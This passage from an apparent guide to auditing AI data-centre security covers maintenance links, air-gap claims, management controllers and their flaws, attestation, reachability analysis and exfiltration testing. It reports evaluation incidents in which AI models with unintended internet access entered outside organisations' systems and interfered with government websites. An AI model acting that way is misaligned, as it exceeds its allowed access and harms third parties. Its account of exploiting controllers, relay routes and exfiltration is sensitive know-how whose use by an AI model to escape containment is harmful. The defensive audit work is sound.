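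The operator can't simply disconnect all of these. Fire regulations may require the alarm line, and a warranty may depend on the maker's access to a cooling unit. Similarly, the Department of Energy notes that inverter manufacturers may keep access for warranty or safety reasons. For equipment from suppliers of concern, the department suggests analysing the firmware in detail and using US-based maintenance companies.

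It is safer to keep a remote maintenance line disconnected and have an employee connect it for each booked session. The auditor can check this by comparing the supplier's list of sessions with the operator's. If the supplier logged in on a night when nobody at the site connected the line, the supplier has another way in. During one session, the auditor should also check which machines the supplier can see. A technician who needs one pump controller but can see forty cooling units, or a management switch, has too much access.

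An operator may also have exposed a control panel to the open internet by accident, perhaps while letting an engineer check temperatures from home. With the operator's permission, the auditor tests the site's public internet addresses from outside to see which respond. Search services that catalogue internet-connected devices can show what was visible in earlier months. A public login page for the cooling system is a serious finding even if the password is strong.

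This test misses two kinds of equipment. A contractor's modem uses an address that belongs to the mobile network, so the address isn't on the site's list. A camera that connects outwards to its maker's cloud service may not respond to anyone else, although the maker can still send it commands. To find the camera's connection, auditors have to examine the traffic leaving the building.

### "This site is air-gapped"

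Suppose the operator of the example hall says that the cluster holding its model weights is air-gapped. If true, this would rule out remote attacks over a network. The claim depends on several others, and the auditor can test each of them.

An operator that says its cluster is air-gapped has to specify what "the cluster" includes. If it means only the servers and storage, the statement doesn't cover the management network and the cooling controls, even though cables connect them to the servers. The auditor should draw a boundary around everything that can exchange data with the cluster, then look for connections that cross it.

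No cable must cross the boundary of an air-gapped network. A firewall doesn't count as an air gap, because it connects two networks and filters the traffic between them. American nuclear inspectors accept firewalls, air gaps and one-way devices as boundaries between security levels, but an operator should state which of these it has. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites that run trained models behind data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Such a site has strong protection but is still connected. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for many users.

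An air gap also requires that no radio works inside, so the auditor needs to do a survey and check the features of each facility device. Even then, the auditor can confirm the air gap only for the day of the inspection. A supplier might connect for an hour every month to do maintenance, and unintended communication kept occurring even on the classified networks that an expert described to RAND. The operator therefore needs logs or permanent monitoring to support a claim about the rest of the year.

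A technician can carry data into or out of an air-gapped system on a laptop or USB drive, even though people usually take "air-gapped" to mean that data can't get in or out. Nuclear inspectors check portable devices separately for this reason.

If an auditor were 95 per cent sure of each of these five points, and the points were independent, the chance that all five held would be about 77 per cent. The points are probably not independent, since a site that is careless about cables may be careless about radios too. The calculation still shows why fairly convincing answers on each point don't make a convincing case that all five hold.

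In the example hall, the claim fails at the second point. Port 41 connects the management network to a cooling-control switch. If that switch also serves the pump controller with the contractor's modem, an unbroken chain of equipment links the servers to the mobile network. Whether traffic can travel the whole way depends on each device's settings, but the operator can no longer call the cluster air-gapped.

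## Management controllers, consoles and debug ports

In the example hall, a stray cable from the cooling controls to the management network matters mainly because that network connects to a management controller in each of the 1,250 servers. Anyone who can log in to a controller as an administrator can do almost anything to its server that a person standing at the rack could do.

### What a management controller can do

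A management controller has its own processor, memory, storage, operating system and user accounts. It runs on auxiliary power, which is live whenever the server is plugged in, so it starts before the server and keeps running after an administrator shuts the server down. Only cutting the mains power stops it, according to *Lights Out*, a conference talk by the security researcher HD Moore (2026).

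If a server's operating system no longer starts, an administrator at home can log in to the management controller and switch the server off and on again. The controller shows the administrator the server's screen and passes on keystrokes. The administrator can then attach a virtual drive, a disk image that the server treats like a plugged-in USB drive, and start the server from it to reinstall the operating system. The controller can also install new firmware on itself and on the server.

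An intruder with the same login can do all of this too. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes using a controller to get into a server's operating system without its password. Secure Boot, which allows only signed software to start, was off on that server. Had it been on, an intruder could have turned it off through the controller, according to the paper, unless a password protected the server's start-up settings. An auditor should therefore check that Secure Boot is on and that this password is set.

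Security software on a server does little against a compromised management controller, because the controller works outside the operating system. In June 2023 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on securing these controllers, summarised in NSA (2023) and CISA (2023). According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, the guidance lists antivirus programs and intrusion detection among the tools that are ineffective against a compromised controller. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk doesn't fix the controller either, because its firmware is stored on a separate chip.

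### 1,250 controllers on one network

Controllers usually share a management network so that a few administrators can look after thousands of servers. If each controller has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a guessable password, the chance that at least one of 1,250 does is 1 − 0.999¹²⁵⁰, or about 71 per cent. An intruder who takes over that controller can then try to reach the other 1,249 through the shared network. They probably run the same firmware, so an exploit that works on one is likely to work on all of them.

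Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes how an intruder might spread through a management network this way and make thousands of servers restart endlessly until staff went to the racks to stop it. The scenario is hypothetical, and Eclypsium sells firmware security products.

The NSA and CISA recommend putting controllers on a separate virtual network, limiting which machines can contact them, and blocking their access to the internet. Moore also advises isolating each controller from the others, TechSpot reports, because controllers on a shared virtual network can still reach one another even when an office laptop can't reach them. Many switches have a setting that allows each port to communicate only with the administrators' machines, so isolating the controllers may not require new cables.

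An intruder may also reach a controller from inside the server it manages. On some makes, software with full administrator rights on the server can change the controller's accounts over an internal link without a controller password. If tenants or AI agents have such rights, they could use this link to get from a computing job into the management network. Moore notes that companies renting out whole servers disable the link. An auditor should ask to see that setting wherever the operator doesn't fully trust the software on a server.

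### Network processors, consoles and debug connectors

Some network cards, such as NVIDIA's BlueField-3, contain a processor that runs its own operating system and handles traffic for the server. Such a card needs its own passwords and updates, but an inventory with one line per server can easily omit it. The card can also have its own management controller. The number of these cards varies by server model and configuration, so the auditor has to look up how many controllers each should have.

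A serial console is a text connection to a server or switch, which administrators use when the normal network fails. A console server is a box that makes dozens of these connections available over a network. If a technician disconnects without logging out, the next person to connect may find an administrator session still open. The auditor should therefore open each connection and confirm that it requires a login.

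A remote keyboard unit, or IP KVM, plugs into a server's video and USB sockets and lets someone use the server remotely. *Researchers disclose vulnerabilities in IP KVMs from 4 manufacturers* (2026) reports that Moore found just over 1,300 of these units exposed to the internet, up from about 1,000 the previous June. Moore warned that a compromised unit often makes it easy to take over the attached server, even one that is otherwise well protected.

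These units can be small enough for a technician to bring one in a pocket and forget to take it away. A unit may be detected by the server as an ordinary keyboard and monitor. Racked servers rarely need either, so the auditor can list the devices attached to every server and inspect in person any server with a keyboard listed.

Debug connectors give engineers direct access to a chip while they develop and test it. Many chips use an interface called JTAG, which can stop the processor and read or change its memory. The manufacturer is supposed to lock this access before shipping, often by permanently setting a fuse inside the chip. If the manufacturer doesn't, someone who opens the server may be able to bypass all its passwords.

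Moore describes two widely used controller chips, the AST2400 and AST2500, that shipped with several internal routes into the controller's memory enabled, including a serial debug route. Firmware can switch these off. The problem became public in January 2019, but affected parts continued to ship for years. An auditor who finds either chip should ask the server's maker which firmware version closes the routes, and check that the server runs it.

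### Flaws found in 2025 and 2026

Security researchers give each publicly known flaw a CVE number and usually score its severity from 0 to 10. The most relevant recent findings about management firmware are below.

| Firmware | What goes wrong | Severity | Administrator login needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085 | The controller accepts someone who hasn't logged in | Critical, 10.0 | No |
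| Supermicro, several flaws disclosed from January 2025 to January 2026 | The controller accepts altered firmware | High | Yes |
| OpenBMC and some systems based on it, 2026 | The controller can skip its login checks | Critical | No |

AMI supplies controller firmware to many server makers. Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in its MegaRAC firmware in March 2025, and Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives the flaw's severity as 10.0. On 25 June, CISA (2025) added it to a catalogue of flaws for which it has evidence of active exploitation. Eclypsium says this was the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists 16 July 2025 as the deadline for US federal agencies to act. The catalogue listing does not show how many servers were affected.

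Controllers had been attacked before. Moore cites ransomware that used them for access in 2018, and iLOBleed, malicious firmware found in 2021 on controllers made by HPE. iLOBleed could erase a server's disks. When an administrator tried to update the controller, it faked the installation and stayed in place. An auditor who only queried that controller for its firmware version could have received a false result.

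Supermicro's management controllers are supposed to reject firmware without a valid signature, but a flaw in this check became public in January 2025 and took three attempts to fix. Researchers at the security company Binarly got around the first fix, and Heise's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* reported two resulting flaws, both rated high severity. Binarly then got around the second round of fixes. Ivanov (2026), writing for Binarly in *Have you patched?*, concludes that the third round, from January 2026, works. He also notes that Supermicro had not replaced its firmware signing keys on the two boards he examined.

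Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* rates the January 2026 flaws as high, and at least one requires a high-privilege login. GCVE (2026) records no known exploitation of the other. But someone who got past a controller's login could use a flaw of this kind to make their access permanent. Given this history, an auditor's reference record has to give the exact firmware version for each board model, not just "patched in October 2025".

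OpenBMC is open-source controller firmware that many companies adapt for their own servers. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a September 2026 post for Moore's company runZero, announced critical flaws that let people bypass OpenBMC's login or gain extra privileges. TechSpot lists NVIDIA's OpenBMC-based systems among those affected by the login flaws. Moore also examined BlueField-3 when studying how far an intruder could get by combining flaws. An operator needs NVIDIA's own security notices to find out which products and versions are affected, because "based on OpenBMC" covers many versions of the code.

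Moore confirmed 123 findings across 31 vendors, 9 of them critical and 14 high. Most require a valid login to exploit, but in four cases, on firmware from three vendors, a combination of flaws worked without one. Moore used AI models to help search 282 firmware versions, using 38 billion tokens (the fragments of text that such models process) in one month. If other researchers and attackers do the same, they may find new flaws faster than operators are used to installing updates.

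Moore also estimated how many controllers an attacker could take over without a password. In a sample of about 130,000 devices inside corporate networks, the share was 8.3 per cent using previously known flaws and 29.2 per cent with the new ones. At the second rate, an attacker could take over 365 of the example hall's 1,250 controllers. But if all the servers are the same model with the same firmware and settings, the real number is more likely to be either zero or 1,250.

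Counts of controllers exposed to the internet vary widely. Moore found about 83,700, while *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a much lower figure from Lava's researchers in July. A response from a controller doesn't necessarily mean that somebody has broken into it. BTW Media points out that a study of exposed controllers recorded 24,650 responses but doesn't show that each one revealed a working password.

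The server's start-up firmware needs updates too. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* describes a flaw, with a severity of 9.5, in EDK II, a toolkit that many manufacturers use to build this firmware. The code that fixes the flaw became public before many manufacturers had updated their products, and there was no known exploitation at the time. Until an update for its servers is available, the operator should record the flaw as an open finding, even if every server has the latest version its manufacturer offers.

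### Counting the controllers

The auditor first has to find all the controllers, including any missing from the list of known ones, by scanning the hall's networks and matching each response to a server. The scan should use several management protocols. Eclypsium's *Exploring BMC Vulnerabilities* notes that searching for Redfish alone, a common modern protocol, finds fewer controllers than searching for several protocols.

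In the example hall, the register lists 1,250 accelerator servers with one controller each. Suppose the scan of the management network finds 1,268 controllers. Matching them to the register one by one shows that some servers' controllers are missing from the scan, so the number of controllers to explain is greater than 18, the difference between the two totals.

| Where the controller is | Number | What to do |
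|---|---|---|
| In a listed accelerator server, on the management network | 1,241 | Check its settings |
| In a listed server, but on the general network | 5 | Move it back to the management network |
| In a listed server, with its cable unplugged | 3 | Secure and update it anyway |
| In a listed server, connected but not responding | 1 | Send a technician |
| In a storage or administration server | 24 | Add it to the list of controllers |
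| In a server marked as retired but still in its rack | 2 | Remove the server or correct the register |
| In an unlisted test server | 1 | Find its owner |
| Total | 1,277 | |

The five controllers on the general network are easy to miss. Many controllers can use either a dedicated socket or one of the server's ordinary network ports, and an administrator can switch between them with a command. After a switch to an ordinary port, the management cable may still be in place and the drawing may look correct, but the controller is reachable through a port whose firewall rules were written for the server. The auditor has to scan the general network as well to find these controllers.

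The three unplugged controllers still have power. The NSA and CISA advise operators to assume an unused controller may be activated someday, because somebody could connect it by accident. A technician can check these controllers through their servers or by briefly connecting them to an isolated laptop.

The auditor should count console servers, remote keyboard units and network processors separately. There is no fixed number of these devices per server, so the auditor has to count them from purchase records, the port map and a look at the racks.

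### Checking passwords, accounts and firmware

With the operator's permission, a script tries the maker's factory password, or the one printed on the label, once on each controller. Moore's data suggest this is worth doing even inside a company network. Across 84 organisations, he found 694 HPE controllers that still had their factory password, only 6 of which were on the public internet. He found the newest firmware version in the group on 269 of these controllers, so somebody had apparently updated the firmware without changing the password. In one older generation, 8.6 per cent of the controllers he could test still had the factory password. The rates for newer generations were close to zero, but he had searched for only one type of factory password, so the low rates don't show that owners had changed it.

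Repairs can also bring back factory passwords, because the controller on a replacement main board may arrive with the maker's settings. The auditor should therefore compare failed checks with recent repairs.

Next, the auditor exports the user accounts from each controller. Each account should belong to a named person or a documented program. Most controllers can't use a company's central account system, according to the NSA and CISA guidance. If an administrator with a personal account on all 1,250 controllers leaves the company, somebody has to delete the account from each controller separately, and any controller that is offline at the time will keep it.

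The auditor then compares firmware versions with the approved ones. The guidance recommends checking for controller updates monthly or quarterly. A compromised controller can report a false version, so the guidance also recommends collecting copies of the firmware and inspecting them for unexpected changes. Copies are more reliable if a technician reads them directly from the storage chip, but this requires opening the server, so it is practical only for a sample.

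To check network separation, the auditor tries to contact a controller from an ordinary server, an office computer and another controller's port. All three attempts should fail. Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* (2022) describes a setting that limits access to known addresses, which gives some protection if a switch is misconfigured. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* recommends similar restrictions for controllers awaiting an update. Moore also advises turning off IPMI, an older management protocol, where possible. One of its weaknesses, publicly known since 2013, is part of the protocol's specification, so a firmware update can't fully remove it.

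The auditor asks each maker which debug ports the model has and how the maker locks them. Some chips can report whether the lock is set, and a script can collect these reports. For other chips, a qualified technician has to connect the maker's debug tool to a few servers that are already open for maintenance and confirm that the chips refuse access.

### How attestation works

All these checks rely partly on what the device reports about itself, except the debug test and the direct reading of the storage chip. Attestation makes such reports harder to falsify by having the device cryptographically sign a statement of its identity and the firmware it started with.

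It depends on a root of trust, a small part of the device that the rest of its security relies on. The root of trust contains a secret signing key and start-up code that nobody should be able to change after manufacture. When the device starts, this code calculates a hash of the first piece of firmware before running it. A hash is a short number that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. The first piece of firmware then hashes the second, and so on.

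The device can combine these measurements into one value:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next piece of firmware)

Here H is the hash function. Each result depends on everything before it, so firmware that starts later can add a measurement but can't erase an earlier one. If somebody has altered the second piece, its measurement is already included in the result by the time it runs.

To check a device, the auditor's computer sends it a new random number. The device signs this number together with its measurements, which are fingerprints of the firmware it started with. The auditor verifies the signature using a certificate from the device's maker. Because the number is new, the answer can't be a recording of an earlier one. The auditor then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the fingerprints of approved firmware. If they match, the device started with approved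 firmware.

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators can sign such statements, and NVIDIA publishes reference values for their firmware and drivers. Main processors and some network chips also support attestation. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, describes these technologies as a patchwork that does not yet cover a whole data centre. On Blackwell, for instance, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the server's main processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues. An auditor would therefore need a valid statement from the main processor as well as from the accelerator. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would have the accelerator control both functions itself.

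Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. A chip maker can build it into a processor, accelerator or network chip, where it measures the firmware and signs the results. It also records whether debug access to the chip is unlocked, so it could replace some of the debug tests. Outsiders can check the design for mistakes, but they still have to trust that the factory followed it, and Caliptra covers only the chip that contains it.

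A server can pass attestation while its management controller runs altered firmware. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs them. The NSA and CISA warn that a server with a TPM doesn't necessarily collect any data about the controller's firmware, and that older servers may have no way to do so. The auditor should ask for a list of the components that each attestation statement covers and check whether the controller is on it.

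### Whether attestation makes opening servers unnecessary

An operator could argue that opening servers is no longer necessary, because every important chip signs a statement about its firmware, the signatures are valid and the measurements match. By this argument, anyone who tampered with a server would have to change one of these chips, and the next check would reveal it.

This argument is fairly strong for altered firmware, which a technician can't see by looking at a board. It is much weaker for added hardware, because a device that is missing from the server's own hardware list, such as a battery-powered tracker, also signs nothing. If a server had 12 chips that could sign and somebody added a thirteenth that couldn't, the auditor would still receive 12 valid statements. Power supplies, fans and cables also usually report nothing that an auditor can verify.

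The reference values can also be wrong. Before AMI fixed its MegaRAC flaw, a server with the vulnerable firmware could have matched the maker's reference values, because that firmware was genuine. Reference values that an operator measures on servers already in the hall have the same weakness as a trusted sample from the same delivery, since somebody may have altered every server beforehand.

A root of trust can also contain mistakes. Ivanov reports that altered firmware ran on one Supermicro board whether or not its root-of-trust protection was on. The flaw was in a check that decides which firmware may run, which is different from attestation. A separate chip that measured all the firmware might still have recorded the change. Even so, an auditor can't treat "root of trust enabled" as proof that the firmware is genuine.

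Physical attacks are the hardest problem for the operator's argument. Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models of commercial accelerators exclude them, so the makers don't promise protection against someone with physical access to the hardware. An auditor who opens a server hopes to detect such a person. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could produce statements with perfect measurements. A valid statement also doesn't prove where the chip is, because the accelerator that signs it could be in another building, with someone relaying the messages.

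The operator can reply that opening servers is impractical at this scale. Two people would need about 78 working days to open all 1,250, and each result would start to go out of date as soon as they closed the server. A script can request a signed statement from every server every day, which amounts to more than 450,000 statements a year. If somebody altered a server's firmware in March, a daily check could reveal it the next morning. A yearly inspection might not reach that server until December, and would probably miss the change even then.

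Attestation lets auditors open fewer servers, but they still need to open some because it can only check the firmware of chips that support it. They can use the time saved to inspect the parts that don't. Aarne suggests combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access records that outsiders can verify, which would partly address physical attacks. Much of the technology exists, but he says it still needs development and precise standards.

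Daily attestation can also help an auditor choose which servers to open. Many kinds of physical tampering require unplugging the server first, which interrupts its series of attestation statements. If a server stops responding for forty minutes one night and no maintenance job explains the gap, the auditor should open it, even if every statement since then has been valid.

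## Configuration gaps and how to test that no route exists

A server can run genuine firmware, have a strong controller password and match every drawing, and still be able to send data to the internet. That depends on the settings of the firewalls, switches and services around it. A configuration gap can arise from a combination of approved settings that each look fine on their own. For example, one firewall rule lets servers fetch software from an internal machine, and another lets that machine download from the internet. Each rule makes sense to the team that wrote it, but together they can create a route between the servers and the internet.

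Someone walking through the hall would not see a configuration gap. To find it, an auditor has to work out which connections the settings allow, or try to make a connection out of the network.

### Test machines that were supposed to be offline

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests how good new models are at hacking before it releases them. In one type of test, the model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of this type in which the machines had live internet access, although the instructions told the model it had none. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection until late July.

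Anthropic began to look for such problems on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have had internet access and found six in which a model had entered the real systems of outside organisations. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The two organisations it had contacted by 30 July had not noticed anything.

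The connection was already open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point. The difference matters to an auditor because a simple connection test can reveal an open path but not an unknown flaw in the software meant to keep a path closed.

Anthropic says the companies might have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by validating every internet path before the tests, watching the logs during them, or reviewing transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. These checks differ in how well they find an open connection. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. A single attempt to connect from an affected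 machine to an outside address would probably have succeeded straight away, revealing the open connection.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan checked for signs of internet access, such as public internet addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

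The first review covered only the runs that Anthropic believed could have had internet access, so it could not find an incident in any other run. Checking a hall from its register has the same weakness. The second search looked for evidence of a connection in a far larger set of transcripts, whether or not anyone expected one.

METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic says METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement was announced on 9 September, so the public account so far comes almost entirely from Anthropic. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but in September it gave more weight to reckless behaviour by the models. It still believes the incidents would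 not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify this configuration before every evaluation. By default, the environment may connect only to the interface the tester uses to reach the model, and the access keys for that interface should stay outside the environment. Anthropic also wants the model's instructions to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which is a claim about the environment that could be false.

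Earlier in the year, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by other companies. An auditor should therefore ask which environments outside the building run the operator's models and who has tested each one.

Some tests need the internet, which makes them harder to contain. Anthropic later found that its models had also interfered with government websites during evaluations, as Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports. The company has stopped running some of the public evaluations involved and moved others to offline versions. An auditor should ask whether the work needs a connection at all before deciding how to filter it.

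### Computing which machines can reach which

The example hall has 1,250 servers, which makes about 1.56 million pairs of sender and receiver. Each sender can also vary its packets, the small units of data it sends. In the older and still common version of the internet protocol, a simple firewall examines 104 bits of each packet's header (the two addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol). Those bits allow about 2 × 10³¹ different headers, so nobody can test a firewall by sending every possible packet.

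Reachability analysis avoids this by calculating from the settings whether a route exists. The auditor exports the rules from every switch, router and firewall, and a program uses them to build a graph with the devices as nodes and the links between them as edges. The program then groups packets that the rules treat alike and follows each group through the graph.

A four-bit header can illustrate the method. There are 16 possible headers, and x stands for a bit that can be 0 or 1. Suppose the first firewall lets through only 1xxx, which leaves eight headers. The second blocks 11xx, which leaves the four headers that match 10xx. If a third device accepts only 0xxx, none of them gets through. The program has covered all 16 headers in three steps without sending a packet.

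Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012), in *Header Space Analysis*, developed a general form of this method. They treat every header as a point in a space with one dimension per bit, and every device as a function that blocks, forwards or changes sets of points. For a path through *n* devices, the packets that arrive are

arriving packets = Tₙ(… T₂(T₁(H)) …)

Here H is the set of all headers the sender could produce, and each T is the function of one device. If the result is empty for every path between two machines, no packet can travel from one to the other, provided the model is correct. If it isn't empty, it shows exactly which packets get through, and this helps the operator find the rule responsible.

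The method works on large networks. Wang reports in the lecture slides *Header Space Analysis* that it took 13 seconds to verify whether one part of a network could reach another. The same research group later worked on networks including Stanford University's backbone, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules, according to *Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (2015), a reader's notes on the paper of that name.

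Batfish, an open-source program, builds a similar model from the configuration files of devices from many manufacturers. An operator can also use it to see what a proposed configuration would change before installing it. Large cloud companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, offer tools that analyse the virtual networks their customers rent. Each tool covers only that company's cloud, so an auditor still has to add the networks in the customer's own buildings and at any other providers.

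The program can only answer questions that somebody asks. *Checking beliefs in dynamic networks* (2015), a reader's notes on another paper, names the choice of rules to check as a major obstacle. One rule in the notes is that customers' virtual machines must not be able to reach the controllers. For the example hall, the auditor needs a list of forbidden connections of this kind:

- workload servers to the internet
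- workload servers to management controllers
- cooling controls to the management network
- the internet to anything inside the hall

The list should come from the site's security requirements. If the auditor derives it from the existing firewall rules, the program will only check those rules against themselves.

### A path that a packet search misses

Suppose part of the hall has five nodes: a workload server, a storage unit, an administrator's computer, a package cache and the internet. The package cache holds copies of software packages so that servers don't have to download them from the internet. If a server requests a package the cache doesn't have, the cache fetches it from the internet and passes it on. The firewalls apply these rules and block everything else.

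| From | To | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Workload server | Internet | Block |
| Workload server | Storage unit | Allow |
| Workload server | Package cache | Allow |
| Package cache | Internet | Allow |
| Administrator's computer | Workload server | Allow |

The auditor asks the program whether any packet can travel from the workload server to the internet. The program starts at the server and finds that packets can reach the storage unit and the cache. Both are endpoints, which accept packets addressed to them but don't forward any. Packets addressed to the internet stop at the firewall, so the program reports that there is no path.

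The program correctly reports that no packet can travel from the server to the internet, but data can still get there through the cache. When the server sends a request, the cache opens a second connection under its own address and sends a new request to the internet. The program treats these as two separate, permitted connections, but the server's request determines what the cache fetches, and the reply comes back to the server. OpenAI (2026) reports that in its July 2026 incident, a package cache that the test machines were allowed to use became an indirect route to the internet.

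The auditor corrects the model by adding an edge inside the cache, from the side that receives requests to the side that makes them. The search now finds a path from the workload server through the cache to the internet. The auditor can label the new edge with what the cache is supposed to let through, such as packages on an approved list.

Besides package caches, services that pass on requests or data include web proxies, mail servers, backup systems, log collectors that report to a cloud service, and name servers, which look up the numerical addresses of websites. To find them, the auditor makes one list of machines that the workload servers can reach and another of machines that can reach the internet. Any machine on both lists may be a relay. In the example, the first list contains the storage unit and the cache, and the second contains only the cache.

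This comparison misses chains of two or more relays. The auditor can find those by running the analysis again, assuming that every machine passes on whatever it receives. The results will include many paths that don't exist in practice, which someone has to rule out one by one. A path deserves a closer look if it was ruled out only because someone assumed that a machine, such as the backup server, would never pass on what it receives.

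The operator could then remove the cache's internet access and have staff check packages before bringing them in, though researchers would wait longer for new ones. Thiergart and colleagues propose something similar for all outside data, which would arrive in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems and move on only after screening. If the operator instead keeps the connection and relies on a list of approved packages, the route still exists, and its safety depends on the cache's software enforcing the list.

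### Trying to get out

Even a careful model may differ from the network, so the auditor should also test the network directly by setting up a server outside the site and trying to connect to it from inside. An administrator's laptop may be subject to different rules from a workload server, so the auditor should run the test as an ordinary job, with the same software, account and network settings as real work.

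One attempt is not enough, because firewalls treat different kinds of traffic differently.

| Attempt from a workload server | If it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Connect to the outside server by name | The server has ordinary internet access |
| Connect to its numerical address | Blocking names was the only protection |
| Connect using IPv6, the newer internet protocol | The firewall rules may cover only the older version |
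| Look up an outside name | The name server passes requests to the outside |
| Ask the package cache for an unapproved package | The cache does not enforce its list |
| Connect to a management controller | The management network is not separate |

A failed connection attempt proves little if the test was broken. The outside server might have been switched off, or the script might have had a typing error. The auditor should therefore run the same script from a machine that is supposed to have internet access and confirm that the outside server records the connection.

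An exfiltration test can also show how much data could leave before anyone noticed. The auditor tries to send out a large file of meaningless data, with a manager's written permission but without warning the security team. If the file leaves and no alarm sounds, the site has both an open route and a monitoring failure. If the transfer stops after two of ten gigabytes, the operator knows that about two gigabytes could leave before the alarm stops a transfer.

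The test can also check speed limits. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would physically limit how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds model weights, so that thieves couldn't get the weights out even if other protections failed. At a limit of one million bits per second, one terabyte would take about 93 days to transfer. The limit has to apply to all outgoing routes combined, since an intruder could use several at once.

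Unused accounts and keys need a separate check, because a reachability graph shows which machines can connect but not who can log in. The auditor exports a list of every account, access key and certificate, with the date each was last used. Any unused for, say, 90 days should be disabled unless someone can explain why they are needed. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold model weights.

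Organisations that audit others can also have their keys stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used it to run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its public systems, including an address that METR had exposed by mistake, but failed to get internal data through that address. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses.

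### The electricity grid's rules

To detect changes to its settings, an operator needs an approved version to compare them with, called a baseline. North American power companies have kept baselines for years under CIP-010, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability and security rules for the grid. CIP-010 is a useful model for data centres because it combines a record of approved settings with a timetable for checking them.

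Under version 4 of the standard, the baseline for each covered system lists the operating system or firmware, the installed software, any custom software, the open network ports and the security patches. Someone has to authorise each change to these items. After the change, staff verify that it has not weakened the required security controls, and they update the baseline within 30 days.

How often a system is checked depends on how much harm it could do. For systems in the highest category, such as large control centres, the company looks for changes to the baseline at least once every 35 days and investigates any unauthorised ones. Systems in the top two categories need a vulnerability assessment at least once every 15 months, which may be a paper review. Systems in the highest category also need an active test at least once every 36 months, and usually another before a new device goes into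 service.

Companies often break these rules. CIP-010 has regularly been among the standards with the most reported violations, though the grid rules encourage companies to report their own mistakes, so a high count partly reflects good record-keeping. In 2019, NERC announced a $10 million penalty against an unnamed group of utilities for 127 violations of its security standards. It partly blamed poor communication between business units about who was responsible for which tasks. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular was a similar problem, but between two companies.

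If a data centre copied the 35-day check, an unauthorised change made at a random time would remain for about 17 days on average before the next check, long enough for a week of model testing to start and finish. A script can export and compare firewall settings within minutes, so a daily comparison is practical. Investigating the differences and keeping the approved version up to date take longer.

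A more basic limit is that a baseline shows only whether the settings have changed. Every device in the five-node example could match its baseline while the route through the cache still existed, because the operator approved both rules that create it. If someone had recorded a baseline of Irregular's test machines while they had internet access, every later comparison would have found them unchanged. The auditor therefore has to test a baseline for forbidden routes before anyone approves it.

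### From "no route was found" to "no route exists"

Suppose the auditor has corrected the model of the example hall, and the operator has removed the package cache's internet access. Reachability analysis finds no forbidden path, and 300 connection attempts all fail. The operator wants the audit report to say that no route exists.

The analysis covers every packet class, not just a sample, so it supports a strong claim about the model. But the claim applies to the hall only if the model contains every device and link. The cooling contractor's modem, an unlisted physical link, isn't in any exported configuration, so the program can't find a path through it. The exported settings must also be the ones in use, because many devices hold both a saved and a running configuration, and an administrator may have changed only the running one. The program has to interpret each maker's rules exactly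 as the device does, and somebody must have added all the relays to the model.

The 300 connection attempts test the actual network rather than the model, so they can reveal open connections that the program might have missed by misreading a rule. But they cover only the machines, destinations and types of traffic that the auditor chose. Suppose the operator runs 10,000 test environments and the auditor picked 300 at random. If 1 per cent of the environments had an open connection, the chance that all 300 attempts would fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If they all fail, the auditor can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the environments are open, but that could still be almost 100 environments.

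If the environments all come from one template and nobody has changed individual copies, they share the same settings, so testing one could be nearly as informative as testing 300. The auditor can compare the settings of all 10,000 environments with the template, then run the connection tests on those that differ and a few that don't.

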